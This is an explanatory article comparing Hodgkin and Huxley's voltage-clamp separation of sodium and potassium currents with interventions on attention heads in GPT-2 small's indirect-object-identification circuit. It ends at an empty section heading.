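# The Voltage Clamp as a Model for Isolating Components of Neural Networks

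## Two systems whose parts act on each other

The voltage clamp is a laboratory method for holding the voltage across a cell's membrane at a chosen value, so that the experimenter can measure the electric current crossing the membrane at that voltage. Kenneth Cole and George Marmont introduced it in 1947, working on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Its best-known use is in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, in which the Cambridge physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) turned clamp measurements into a mathematical account of the nerve impulse.

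Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts, use a method that looks similar. They fix one internal quantity of the network at a chosen value, let the rest of the computation run, and measure the change in the output. Both groups intervene because the parts of a nerve membrane alter one another's behaviour, as do the parts of a network, so a record of the intact system at work does not show which part did what.

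### The nerve membrane

A membrane separates the fluid inside a cell from the fluid outside. Both contain ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules), but in different amounts. A nerve cell has a large excess of potassium inside, as Brown notes in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, and a large excess of sodium outside. The voltage between inside and outside is called the membrane potential. In a resting squid fibre it is about −65 millivolts (mV), with the inside negative.

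Ions cross mainly through ion channels, proteins with a pore that often admits only one kind of ion. In many channels the membrane potential acts on the shape of the protein and so opens or closes the pore. The charge that one kind of ion carries across the membrane is an ionic current, and its size depends on two things: the conductance, meaning how easily that ion gets through, and the driving voltage. For sodium,

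sodium current = sodium conductance × (membrane potential − sodium equilibrium potential)

The equilibrium potential is the voltage at which the electrical force on the ion balances its tendency to diffuse from the concentrated side to the dilute side. For sodium in the squid fibre it is about +55 mV. At rest the driving voltage is therefore −65 − 55 = −120 mV, and the minus sign means that sodium flows inward. The potassium current follows an equation of the same form, but potassium's equilibrium potential is slightly below the resting potential, so potassium flows out during an impulse.

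Hodgkin and Huxley treated these routes as parallel branches of an electrical circuit, next to a further branch for the membrane's capacity to store charge. When no electrode supplies current and the voltage is the same all along the membrane, whatever the ions carry across must charge or discharge that capacity:

capacity × rate of change of membrane potential = −(sodium current + potassium current + leak current)

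The leak is a small current of chloride and other ions. The equation would be easy to solve if the conductances were constant, but the sodium and potassium conductances depend steeply on the membrane potential. A change of only 4 mV can multiply the sodium conductance by *e*, about 2.7, and a change of 12 mV along that part of the curve would multiply it by about twenty.

A stimulus makes the inside of the fibre a little less negative, which opens some sodium channels. Sodium flows in, making the inside even less negative and opening more sodium channels. This feedback loop makes the potential rise rapidly. Two slower changes then bring it back down. The sodium channels shut, even though the voltage that opened them persists, and potassium channels open and let potassium out. The whole event, called an action potential, lasts a few milliseconds.

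An experimenter who wants to know how the channels respond to voltage has to vary the voltage. But a large enough change sets off an action potential, which moves the voltage away from the value the experimenter chose. The recorded voltage then reflects all the conductances at once. Such recordings can still rule out a theory. In 1902 Julius Bernstein proposed that the resting membrane lets only potassium through and loses this selectivity during an impulse, which should bring the potential to about zero. Electrodes inside squid fibres later showed it rising to tens of millivolts above zero. But these recordings don't show how much current each ion carried at each moment.

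The same loop can disturb experiments meant to stop it. When a clamp holds the voltage imperfectly, sodium current sometimes spikes after an odd delay. *Resolving artefacts in voltage-clamp experiments with computational modelling* suggests that this happens because a small inward current shifts the voltage slightly, which increases the current, and the cycle repeats until the membrane reaches its threshold.

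### The transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, which initially encodes the token and its place in the text. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, uses 768 numbers per position and has 12 layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it in two steps.

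In each layer, 12 attention heads carry out the first step. They are the only components that move information from one token position to another. For the current position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, and the weights add up to one. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a head by two matrices, one that determines the weights and one that determines what the head copies from the positions it weights.

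The second step is the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each position separately and passes the vector through one hidden layer of neurons with a nonlinear response. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write out the two steps for a layer that receives the stream *x*. In words:

*z* = *x* + the outputs of all heads, computed from *x*

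new *x* = *z* + the output of the MLP, computed from *z*

The attention heads in one layer do not act on each other directly. That layer's MLP responds to all of them, and every later layer responds to everything before it.

Before each step the network normalises the vector by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by a measure of their spread. After the last layer it normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to one.

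At the last token position of GPT-2 small, the final vector is the sum of the starting code, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, which makes 157 terms, plus constant offsets. If the divisor in the last normalisation stays fixed, each term adds its own share to every logit, just as ionic currents add up at any instant. The two systems also pose a similar difficulty, because each component computes its term from the sum of the earlier terms. Changing one head in layer 5 therefore changes the outputs of later heads and MLPs. Even if no later component uses an output, its share of the logits depends partly on the other terms, since a larger total increases the divisor and shrinks that share.

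### Indirect object identification

The running example is a small grammatical task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". John is the subject and occurs twice. Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. The prompts come from 15 templates filled with single-token names, so token positions line up between prompts with the same template.

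The measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. Because a logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, this means that the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it requires the right name to beat every other token, not just the other name. The average probability of the right name in Wang and colleagues' prompts was only 49%. The logit difference leaves out everything that raises or lowers both names' logits equally, including whatever makes a name likely at all.

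A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that carry out roughly this procedure and sorted them into seven groups. In the table, 9.6 stands for head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
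| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the token after the first "John", using what the previous-token heads wrote there |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
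| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over copying when an experimenter removes the name movers |

Some of these labels are only approximate. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, and one of the others favours "John". The account also leaves the MLP layers running without explaining them. Removing any single MLP layer after the first left performance good, but removing all of those layers made the model unable to do the task.

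GPT-2 small is much smaller than current models, and its circuit for this task may not resemble a larger model's. It is useful because it is easier to study, as was the squid fibre, which can be a millimetre thick and so had room for electrodes. Wang and colleagues compare their study to work on model organisms in biology. Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider the circuit the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model, and the most common benchmark for methods that locate components.

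For experiments on the task, the experimenter needs a second, altered prompt to supply the values at which to hold a component. The pass on the prompt under study is the clean run, and the pass on the altered prompt is the counterfactual run. Two kinds of altered prompt are common.

One kind of prompt swaps the names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer becomes "John". The other kind uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice and no answer is right. Wang and colleagues used this second kind in their experiments because it removes both the repetition and the original names but keeps the grammar.

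The choice of counterfactual prompt determines which components an experiment can find. In a swapped prompt one name still occurs twice, so a head that detects repetition produces much the same output in both runs, and replacing one output with the other changes little. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by how far the logit difference fell when they replaced a head's clean output with its counterfactual one. Induction head 5.5 ranked second when the counterfactual prompt used three unrelated names, but none of the four induction heads would have ranked in the top 26 with swapped names.

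"Swapped" also needs defining, because two different swaps make "John" the right answer. Exchanging the names everywhere, as in the example above, leaves the repeated name second in the opening clause. Changing only the last "John" to "Mary" puts the repeated name first. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and position had the larger effect in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the two swaps are different experiments.

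### What a reading belongs to

When an experimenter holds one variable fixed to measure another, the result may describe the part being studied or only the arrangement that the clamp created. In a membrane, experimenters measure the current at a fixed voltage and hope it shows how the channels respond to voltage, including when the voltage is free to change. In a network, they measure the change in the logit difference while holding one head at a chosen value, and hope to learn something about that head.

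S-inhibition head 8.6 gives a reason for doubt. In experiments on 1,000 pairs of prompts, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran the clean prompt but replaced this head's output with the one it had produced on a prompt with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 1.21, more than for any other head. When they instead ran the prompt with unrelated names and gave the head its clean output, the logit difference changed by −0.02, which ranked the head 133rd out of 144. The two experiments exchanged the same two outputs and differed only in the state of the rest of the network, so neither number measures the head alone. The results probably differ because head 8.6 works by steering the name movers, and a prompt about Alice, Tom and Peter contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for them to copy.

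In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that mechanistic interpretability aims to decompose a network and "study its parts in isolation". Vaidvanathan and colleagues reply that the field has so far tacitly assumed that a part has a modular explanation.

The comparison with the voltage clamp is an analogy that nobody seems to have worked out in print, and it could fail in more than one place. The conductances of a membrane affect one another through a single number, the membrane potential. Hodgkin and Huxley concluded that permeability depends on this potential and not on the current, because the sodium current kept the same time course even when they lowered the sodium concentration enough to reverse its direction. Holding the potential fixed therefore breaks the feedback loop between the conductances. A transformer has no such loop within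 a single pass, since influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. But that influence runs through hundreds of numbers at every position, so when one head is clamped, the rest of the residual stream can still carry information past it.

The two systems also differ in what is uncertain about their parts. Hodgkin and Huxley did not know what their parts were made of. Their papers never mention ion channels, as *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out, and describe the currents without committing to any structure that produces them. They divided the current by ion, and later work showed that sodium and potassium do have separate channels. In GPT-2 small, every weight can be inspected, but it is unclear where one part ends and the next begins. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers are not natural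 units, partly because a single neuron or head can respond to several unrelated things. If they are right, even a measurement that perfectly isolated one head could mix several mechanisms.

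## How Hodgkin and Huxley separated sodium from potassium current

Hodgkin and Huxley separated the sodium and potassium currents in two steps. They first clamped the membrane at a chosen voltage and measured the total current. Then they repeated the measurement with less sodium in the water around the fibre and calculated from the two totals how much current each ion had carried. Cole and Marmont had already used the clamp, but without changing the sodium concentration.

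### Cole and Marmont's long electrode

Current delivered at one point inside a nerve fibre leaks out as it spreads along the interior, so the voltage across the membrane falls with distance. Marmont, who worked in Cole's institute at the University of Chicago, avoided this by running a long bare wire down the inside of the fibre. Metal conducts so much better than the fibre's contents that the voltage is nearly the same along the whole length beside the wire.

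A feedback circuit controlled the current going into the wire. According to Huxley's memoir *Kenneth Stewart Cole* (1996), Marmont created the first voltage clamp when, at Cole's suggestion, he added a second mode in which the circuit controlled the voltage. Brown, however, credits the invention to Marmont. Marmont preferred to control the current, so he and Cole took only a few records in the voltage-control mode in the summer of 1947.

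Those few records already had the main features that Hodgkin and Huxley later found. A free fibre either fires a full action potential or doesn't fire, but under the clamp the current changed smoothly with the voltage. Over a certain range of voltages it flowed inward for a while, and would have set off an action potential if the feedback had not prevented it. An outward current followed, but it faded. Marmont was using one wire both to pass current and to measure voltage, and a large current changes the voltage at the metal's surface, an effect called polarisation.

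Hodgkin saw the equipment in the spring of 1948 and used what he learned to build his own. It bothered him that the inward current in the American records began only after a short delay. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, this delay did not fit Huxley's simulations of the action potential. Hodgkin and Huxley blamed slow electronics, but Cole cited the delay against their theory at a conference in Paris in 1949. Hodgkin and Huxley's own later records confirmed the delay, and Huxley writes that it became important in the final form of their model.

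### The clamp circuit

Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz (1952) describe the improved apparatus in *Measurement of Current-Voltage Relations in the Membrane of the Giant Axon*. They wound two silver wires, each 20 micrometres thick, in separate spirals around a glass capillary 70 micrometres wide. One wire measured the voltage and the other delivered current, so polarisation of the current wire hardly affected the measurement. The axons were 400 to 800 micrometres across, but the electrode had to be narrower than about 150 micrometres because earlier experiments had shown that axons survive badly with anything wider inside them.

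Hodgkin and Huxley first pushed a plain glass tube 25 to 30 millimetres down the fibre. This bored a path for the wires, which would otherwise have buckled. It also let the researchers check that the resting and action potentials were reasonably uniform along the fibre. With the wires in place and the feedback disconnected, they gave the fibre a brief shock. If the resulting action potential was smaller than about 85 mV, they stopped the experiment.

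The feedback worked as a loop. An amplifier compared the voltage across the membrane with a command voltage set by the experimenter, and sent a current through the second wire in whatever direction reduced the difference. How closely the membrane follows the command depends on the amplifier's gain, the factor by which it multiplies that difference. For a simplified clamp, Halliwell, Plant and colleagues, in *Voltage clamp techniques*, derive

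membrane potential = (gain × command − access resistance × current) / (1 + gain)

where the access resistance is whatever lies between the amplifier and the membrane. With a gain of 400, roughly what Hodgkin and colleagues had at steady voltages, a command of 100 mV would produce 99.75 mV before any loss in the access resistance. A higher gain shrinks both errors. In tests on each fibre the recorded voltage followed the command with a lag of about a microsecond and an accuracy of 1 to 2%.

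The feedback loop also provides a way to measure the current through the membrane. While the voltage is steady, the current wire must deliver as much charge as crosses the membrane, because any mismatch would charge the membrane and change the voltage. If sodium carries positive charge into the fibre, the amplifier draws the same amount out. Hodgkin and colleagues measured this current outside the fibre, as it flowed through sea water of known resistance. They enclosed the fibre in a box with three compartments and measured only the current from the middle one, to exclude current from the ends of the clamped stretch.

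### The terms that the clamp removes

Consider the current that an electrode has to supply to a short stretch of the fibre. It has three parts:

total current = capacity current + ionic current + axial current

The capacity current flows only while the voltage is changing, and the ionic current is the sum of the sodium, potassium and leak currents. The axial current flows along the inside of the fibre to or from neighbouring stretches, and it depends on the curvature of the voltage as a function of distance.

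The long wire makes the voltage the same everywhere along the clamped stretch, so the axial current vanishes. Capacity current flows only while the voltage is changing, so the experimenter changes the voltage in a sudden step, which confines the capacity current to a brief surge. The feedback then holds the voltage constant. When Hodgkin and colleagues stepped the voltage by 40 mV, the surge peaked at about 4.5 milliamperes per square centimetre of membrane (mA/cm²) and was practically over in 50 microseconds. The ionic currents develop over milliseconds, so almost all the current after the surge is ionic.

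Hodgkin and Huxley also used the surge of current to calculate the membrane's capacity. The surge delivered about 35 billionths of a coulomb per square centimetre, and dividing that charge by 40 mV gives a capacity of about 0.9 microfarads per square centimetre. This matched the value they obtained by giving other fibres short shocks.

The ionic current followed the surge. Outward current is positive here, following the modern convention; the 1952 papers use the opposite signs. In one fibre at about 4 °C, depolarising the membrane by 65 mV (making the inside less negative) produced a current that reached −0.6 mA/cm², then reversed and rose to +1.3 mA/cm². A step of the same size in the other direction produced a nearly constant current of only −0.03 mA/cm². The early inward current was large enough to explain the action potential, because without the clamp's feedback it would have depolarised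 the membrane at about 750 volts per second, the same order of magnitude as the fastest rise in an unclamped fibre.

When a membrane contains several types of channel, the amplifier measures their combined current, as *Exploring the Coordination of Cardiac Ion Channels With Action Potential Clamp Technique* explains, so even a perfect clamp does not separate the ionic currents. A reading of −0.20 mA/cm² could mean a sodium current of −0.20 and no potassium current, −0.55 of sodium and +0.35 of potassium, or −2.00 and +1.80. The shape of the curve suggests an early inward current and a late outward one, but it does not show when one ends and the other begins. Cole and Marmont had reached this point, and according to Huxley they could not go further because they lacked solutions with altered sodium.

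### Replacing sodium with choline

Hodgkin and Katz had found in 1947 that the action potential depends on sodium entering the fibre, so sodium was the obvious ion to change. In *Currents Carried by Sodium and Potassium Ions Through the Membrane*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) replaced the sodium in sea water with choline, an inert, positively charged organic ion, because only removing the sodium would have changed the water's total concentration. A fibre in choline sea water can't fire, but its resting potential does not decline. Hodgkin and Huxley also mixed choline sea water with ordinary sea water to make solutions with 30% and 10% of the normal sodium.

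With no sodium outside the fibre, a depolarisation of 65 mV no longer produced inward current. A small early hump of outward current appeared instead. The fibre still contained sodium, and some of it could now leave with none coming in. The late outward current changed little, though its steady level was 15 to 20% lower. When Hodgkin and Huxley put ordinary sea water back, the inward current returned.

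A fibre slowly deteriorates during an experiment, gaining sodium while its resting potential declines. A difference between two successive runs might therefore reflect this deterioration rather than the change of solution. To correct for this, Hodgkin and Huxley applied a series of voltage steps in one solution, then in the other, then in the first again. They averaged the first and third series before comparing them with the second.

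Hodgkin and Huxley also corrected for capacity current and for differences in resting potential. They estimated the capacity surge from steps in the opposite direction, where almost all the early current was capacity current, then scaled it to each step and subtracted it. The resting potential was up to 4 mV more negative in the low-sodium solutions, so they matched the runs by the voltage reached rather than the size of the step. For example, a 56 mV step in sea water corresponded to a 60 mV step in 10% sodium.

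### From two totals to two currents

At each voltage they now had two curves of ionic current against time: *I* in sea water and *I′* in the low-sodium solution. Each was the sum of a sodium current and a potassium current, which made four unknown curves. To reduce the number they assumed that:

1. The potassium current is the same in both solutions.
2. The sodium current has the same time course in both solutions, although its size and direction may differ. A constant, *k*, therefore relates the two: the sodium current in the low-sodium solution is *k* times the one in sea water.
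3. The potassium current does not change at the start of the step, for about a third of the time that the sodium current takes to reach its peak.

The clamp makes the assumption about potassium plausible, because potassium channels respond to voltage and the voltage was nominally the same in both runs. In a transformer the corresponding assumption would often be false, since later heads respond to the output of earlier heads. Even in the fibre the data did not quite support it, because the late outward current for a given step was 10 to 20% smaller in the low-sodium solution. Correcting for the resting potential removed part of the difference. Hodgkin and Huxley thought that imperfections in the clamp might account for the rest, and they adopted the assumption provisionally.

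Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that the potassium current did not change at the very start of the voltage step because the current records at the sodium equilibrium potential, where sodium carries no net current, began flat. If the potassium current had started to change at once, these records would have sloped from the beginning.

With *I*<sub>Na</sub> and *I*<sub>K</sub> for the sodium and potassium currents in sea water, the assumptions give

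*I* = *I*<sub>Na</sub> + *I*<sub>K</sub>

*I′* = *kI*<sub>Na</sub> + *I*<sub>K</sub>

Hodgkin and Huxley estimated *k* from the start of the voltage step, while the potassium current is not changing. Every change in *I* then comes from sodium, and *I′* changes *k* times as much, so they plotted *I′* against *I* and took the slope as *k*. A constant current of other ions, present in both runs, doesn't affect this slope, but it could affect the ratio of the currents.

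Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the potassium current and leaves *I* − *I′* = (1 − *k*)*I*<sub>Na</sub>. Therefore

*I*<sub>Na</sub> = (*I* − *I′*) / (1 − *k*)

and putting this back into the first equation gives

*I*<sub>K</sub> = (*I′* − *kI*) / (1 − *k*)

These hold at every moment of the step, so two measured curves and one number yield the complete time course of both currents.

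Suppose, with made-up numbers, that at some moment *I* is −0.20 mA/cm², *I′* is +0.40 mA/cm² and *k* is −0.10. The sodium current is (−0.20 − 0.40)/1.10, or about −0.55 mA/cm², and the potassium current is (0.40 − 0.02)/1.10, or about +0.35 mA/cm².

| Solution | Sodium current | Potassium current | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea water | −0.55 | +0.35 | −0.20 |
| Low sodium | +0.05 | +0.35 | +0.40 |

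*Illustrative values in mA/cm², rounded.*

Outward potassium current cancelled more than half of the sodium current in the sea-water record. The negative *k* means that sodium flowed in opposite directions in the two solutions.

Dividing by 1 − *k* corrects for the small outward sodium current in the low-sodium run. Subtracting one record from the other would count that current as part of the inward current in sea water, giving −0.60 instead of −0.55 in this example. Brown points out that textbooks usually describe Hodgkin and Huxley's method as this simple subtraction.

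The value of *k* varies with voltage. It is positive where sodium flows inward in both solutions, and negative where sodium flows inward in sea water but outward in the low-sodium solution. At the sodium equilibrium potential for sea water, *k* becomes infinite because there is no sodium current to multiply, but the equations are unnecessary there because the whole ionic current in sea water is *I*<sub>K</sub>. The method would work badly if *k* were close to 1, because the total ionic currents in the two solutions would be nearly equal, and dividing their small difference by the small number 1 − *k* would magnify every measurement error.

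Hodgkin and Huxley's potassium curves also include a small leak of other ions, because their equations assign to *I*<sub>K</sub> any current that stays constant in time and does not depend on outside sodium. These experiments did not show that potassium carries the late current. Hodgkin and Huxley would have learned little by changing the outside potassium concentration, because the late current flows outward. They relied instead on earlier evidence about the falling phase of the action potential and on unpublished experiments that traced potassium in cuttlefish fibres.

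### Checks on the separation

Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that only the consistency of the results could justify the assumptions. Their best numerical check concerned the identity of the early current and did not need the separation equations. If sodium carries that current, it should vanish at sodium's equilibrium potential, which depends on the ratio of sodium outside to sodium inside. Lowering the outside concentration should then lower this potential by

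shift = (*RT*/*F*) × ln(normal outside sodium / reduced outside sodium)

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *F* the charge on a mole of ions. At the temperatures of these experiments *RT*/*F* is about 24 mV. The inside concentration, which they had not measured, cancels out of the formula.

To find the equilibrium potential they looked for the step at which the ionic current started off level, neither dipping nor rising. They interpolated between steps that were usually 7 mV apart. Four comparisons on two fibres gave these results:

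| Fibre | Sodium outside, compared with sea water | Observed shift (mV) | Predicted shift (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 30 | 28.9 |
| 20 | 10% | 55 | 55.3 |
| 21 | 10% | 56 | 55.6 |
| 21 | 10% | 54 | 55.6 |

Every observed value was within 2 mV of its prediction. An early current carried largely by some other ion would not have followed the sodium concentration this closely. The absolute value of the potential was also reasonable. It implied 60 to 70 millimoles of sodium per kilogram of water inside the fibre, which is between the values chemical analyses had found, about 50 in fresh fibres and about 100 in fibres kept for two or three hours.

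The potassium curves provided a separate test of the assumption that the sodium current has the same time course in both solutions. At the sodium equilibrium potential, the potassium current can be read directly from the sea-water record. At other voltages, it has to be calculated from the equations. If the sodium current's time course had differed between the solutions, some of that current would have remained in the calculated potassium curves, and they would probably have looked different from the directly measured one. The curves had the same general shape at every voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley called this a check "to some extent", which seems fair, since a similar shape can't exclude small errors.

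They also asked whether theory could predict the sodium current in the low-sodium solutions. If each ion crosses the membrane without regard to the others, then

*k* = (*r*e<sup>*u*</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>*u*</sup> − 1)

Here *r* is the outside sodium as a fraction of normal, and *u* is the distance from the membrane potential up to the sodium equilibrium potential, divided by *RT*/*F*. For a 56 mV step in fibre 21, with 10% sodium, *u* is about 1.76 and *k* is about −0.09. The predicted peak currents varied with voltage as the measured ones did but were too small, so Hodgkin and Huxley had to multiply them by 1.20, 1.33 and 1.60 in three experiments. They attributed the extra current to the more negative resting potential in the low-sodium solutions, which allows a later depolarisation to produce more sodium current.

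Hodgkin and Huxley concluded that sodium ions cross the membrane independently of one another, which Brown calls erroneous. Their separation of the currents is valid either way, because they took *k* from the measured slope and not from the independence formula. In another of the 1952 papers, they did use that formula as a shortcut. For a fibre in choline sea water, they subtracted the two records and multiplied the result by 0.92, a factor calculated from the formula.

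*The Components of Membrane Conductance in the Giant Axon of Loligo* (Hodgkin and Huxley, 1952) describes a test to identify the early current. Hodgkin and Huxley depolarised a fibre to its sodium equilibrium potential for 0.28 milliseconds and then returned it to rest. In sea water, almost no ionic current flowed during the step, but a large inward current appeared as soon as the step ended and then died away. In choline sea water, which contains no sodium, current flowed out during the step and none followed it. Sodium explains both results, because the step opens a path for it in either solution. In sea water, the inward and outward flows of sodium balance until the voltage returns to rest, when sodium rushes in before the path closes. In choline sea water, sodium flows out during the step, but there is none outside to flow in afterwards.

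For an 84 mV step, the calculated sodium currents changed direction about 2 milliseconds after the start, which should be impossible because sodium can flow only one way when the voltage and concentrations are fixed. Hodgkin and Huxley called the result "clearly inconsistent" and traced it to the gap between the late currents in the two solutions. In the illustrative example, if the sodium current has stopped and the late current is +1.00 in sea water but only +0.85 in the low-sodium solution, the true sodium current is zero. With *k* still at −0.10, however, the equation for sodium gives (1.00 − 0.85)/1.10, an outward current of about +0.14.

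Hodgkin and Huxley attributed the discrepancy to the clamp. There was a small resistance in series with the membrane, about 7 ohms for a square centimetre, so a current of 1 mA/cm² made the true membrane potential differ from the recorded one by about 7 mV. The amplifier could correct for most of this, but the correction tended to damage fibres, so they left it off in experiments where a fibre had to last through several changes of solution. The outward current also declined slowly during large, long steps. They called this a polarisation effect too, but could not determine where it arose.

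The same errors cast doubt on one of Hodgkin and Huxley's main findings, that the sodium current rises to a peak and then falls while the voltage stays constant. If the errors were larger than they thought, the fall could be as spurious as the reversal. In a preliminary account in 1949, they had assumed that the sodium current did not fall. By 1952, better technique, other kinds of experiment and occasional records of total current had persuaded them that it did. In one such record, from a fibre in choline sea water at 20 °C, the total outward current peaked at about 0.2 milliseconds, dipped, and rose again to a plateau. This record involved no subtraction, and a potassium current alone could have produced it only by having an implausible double hump. They still considered their estimates of sodium current late in a step quite unreliable.

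Hodgkin and Huxley then divided each separated current by its driving voltage to obtain a conductance. In the illustrative example, if the membrane were 43 mV below the sodium equilibrium potential, a sodium current of −0.55 mA/cm² would mean a conductance of about 13 mS/cm². The sodium current reverses at the equilibrium potential, but the conductance curves showed no marked change there. After a depolarisation, the sodium conductance rose quickly and then declined, while the potassium conductance rose later, along an S-shaped curve, and stayed high. In fresh fibres, both conductances reached similar maxima of about 30 to 35 mS/cm².

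### Separation with channel-blocking drugs

Physiologists now usually separate the currents with drugs that block one kind of channel. *Firing frequency and entrainment maintained in primary auditory neurons* describes tetrodotoxin as a reversible and highly specific blocker of voltage-gated sodium channels. Tetraethylammonium blocks many potassium channels. When a drug blocks the sodium current completely, *k* is zero and the 1952 equations reduce to the textbook subtraction, *I*<sub>Na</sub> = *I* − *I′* and *I*<sub>K</sub> = *I′*.

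*Striatal neuron dysfunction in C9ORF72-FTD/ALS* describes a recent version of this separation. The researchers stepped nerve cells from −70 to +30 mV, repeated the step with tetrodotoxin in the bath, and took the difference as the sodium current. They left the tetrodotoxin in and isolated a slow potassium current by comparing records with and without tetraethylammonium. They isolated a faster potassium current with the clamp itself, by comparing a record that began at a voltage that made those channels ready to open with one that began at a voltage that inactivated them.

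Another approach is to block every current except the one of interest, which makes subtraction unnecessary. *How to differentiate induced pluripotent stem cells into sensory neurons* recorded sodium currents with potassium channels blocked by tetraethylammonium and 4-aminopyridine, and calcium channels by cadmium. Ion substitution is also still used. *Short Cationic ACTH-Related Peptides Can Modulate the NaV1.8 Channel Functioning* combines choline in the bath, potassium-free solutions, and tetrodotoxin to record from one type of sodium channel that the toxin does not block. Another tetrodotoxin-resistant type sometimes contributed a slower current, and the researchers ended a recording when they recognised it.

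Using drugs to separate the currents still requires assuming that the other currents stay the same. Some potassium channels open in response to sodium, so blocking sodium entry can also close them. *In-situ recording of ionic currents in projection neurons and Kenyon cells* reports that tetrodotoxin strongly reduced the potassium currents in honeybee neurons. *Heterozygous expression of a Kcnt1 gain-of-function variant has differential effects* describes tetrodotoxin subtraction as a way to measure a sodium-activated potassium current.

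## Why fixing the voltage isolates the channels, and when it fails

In an unclamped fibre, removing one current changes the others. Blocking the sodium channels prevents the action potential, so the voltage never rises far enough to open most of the potassium channels, and most of the potassium current disappears too. Holding the voltage fixed prevents this, but only if the membrane meets certain conditions.

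### The conditions in the equations

The conditions are visible in the model that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their measurements. With current from an electrode added, the equation for the voltage is

*C* d*V*/d*t* = −(*I*<sub>Na</sub> + *I*<sub>K</sub> + *I*<sub>leak</sub>) + *I*<sub>app</sub>

where *C* is the membrane's capacity, *V* the membrane potential and *I*<sub>app</sub> the applied current. Burghi, Schoukens and Sepulchre (2020), in *Feedback Identification of conductance-based models*, write the three currents, in microamperes per square centimetre, as

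*I*<sub>Na</sub> = 120 *m*³*h* (*V* − 55)

*I*<sub>K</sub> = 36 *n*⁴ (*V* + 77)

*I*<sub>leak</sub> = 0.3 (*V* + 54.4)

The letters *m*, *h* and *n* stand for gating variables, numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state of the channels. A rise in *m* opens the sodium channels, a fall in *h* shuts them, and a rise in *n* opens the potassium channels. Each gating variable moves towards a target that depends on the voltage, at a speed that also depends on the voltage. For *m*,

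d*m*/d*t* = (*m*<sub>∞</sub>(*V*) − *m*) / *τ*<sub>m</sub>(*V*)

where *m*<sub>∞</sub> is the target and *τ*<sub>m</sub> the time constant. Writing the three gating variables as one vector *w* gives

d*w*/d*t* = *A*(*V*)*w* + *b*(*V*)

The matrix *A* is diagonal. It has −1/*τ*<sub>m</sub>, −1/*τ*<sub>h</sub> and −1/*τ*<sub>n</sub> along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

Those zeros are the most important condition. A nonzero entry in the row for *n* and the column for *m* would mean that the state of the sodium channels directly changed the potassium channels. With zeros there, the two types of channel can influence each other only by changing *V*, so if the amplifier holds *V* fixed, each gating variable follows its own equation regardless of the others.

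The currents must also add, as they do in the first equation, so that removing the sodium current deletes one term and leaves the others unchanged. But *m* and *h* are multiplied together within the sodium term, so the sodium current can't be split into a part due to each. A step to a fixed voltage can therefore separate sodium current from potassium current, but it can't by itself separate the opening of the sodium channels from their inactivation. Hodgkin and Huxley used pairs of voltage steps to separate those two processes.

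Finally, the channels must forget their past. At a fixed voltage the solution for *m* is

*m*(*t*) = *m*<sub>∞</sub> + (*m*(0) − *m*<sub>∞</sub>) e<sup>−*t*/*τ*<sub>m</sub></sup>

so the effect of the starting value *m*(0) dies away. The longest time constant in the model is about 8.6 milliseconds, and after 43 milliseconds at one voltage less than 1% of any initial difference remains. An experimenter can rest the fibre, apply a step, change the solution, rest the fibre again and repeat the step from the same starting state. If the channels did not forget, a comparison of the two records would mix the effect of the new solution with the effects of earlier steps.

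The voltage does not have to be constant. Burghi and colleagues prove that two sets of gating variables starting in different states converge exponentially when subject to the same changing voltage. Control theorists call this property contraction.

### Strong feedback and the inverse system

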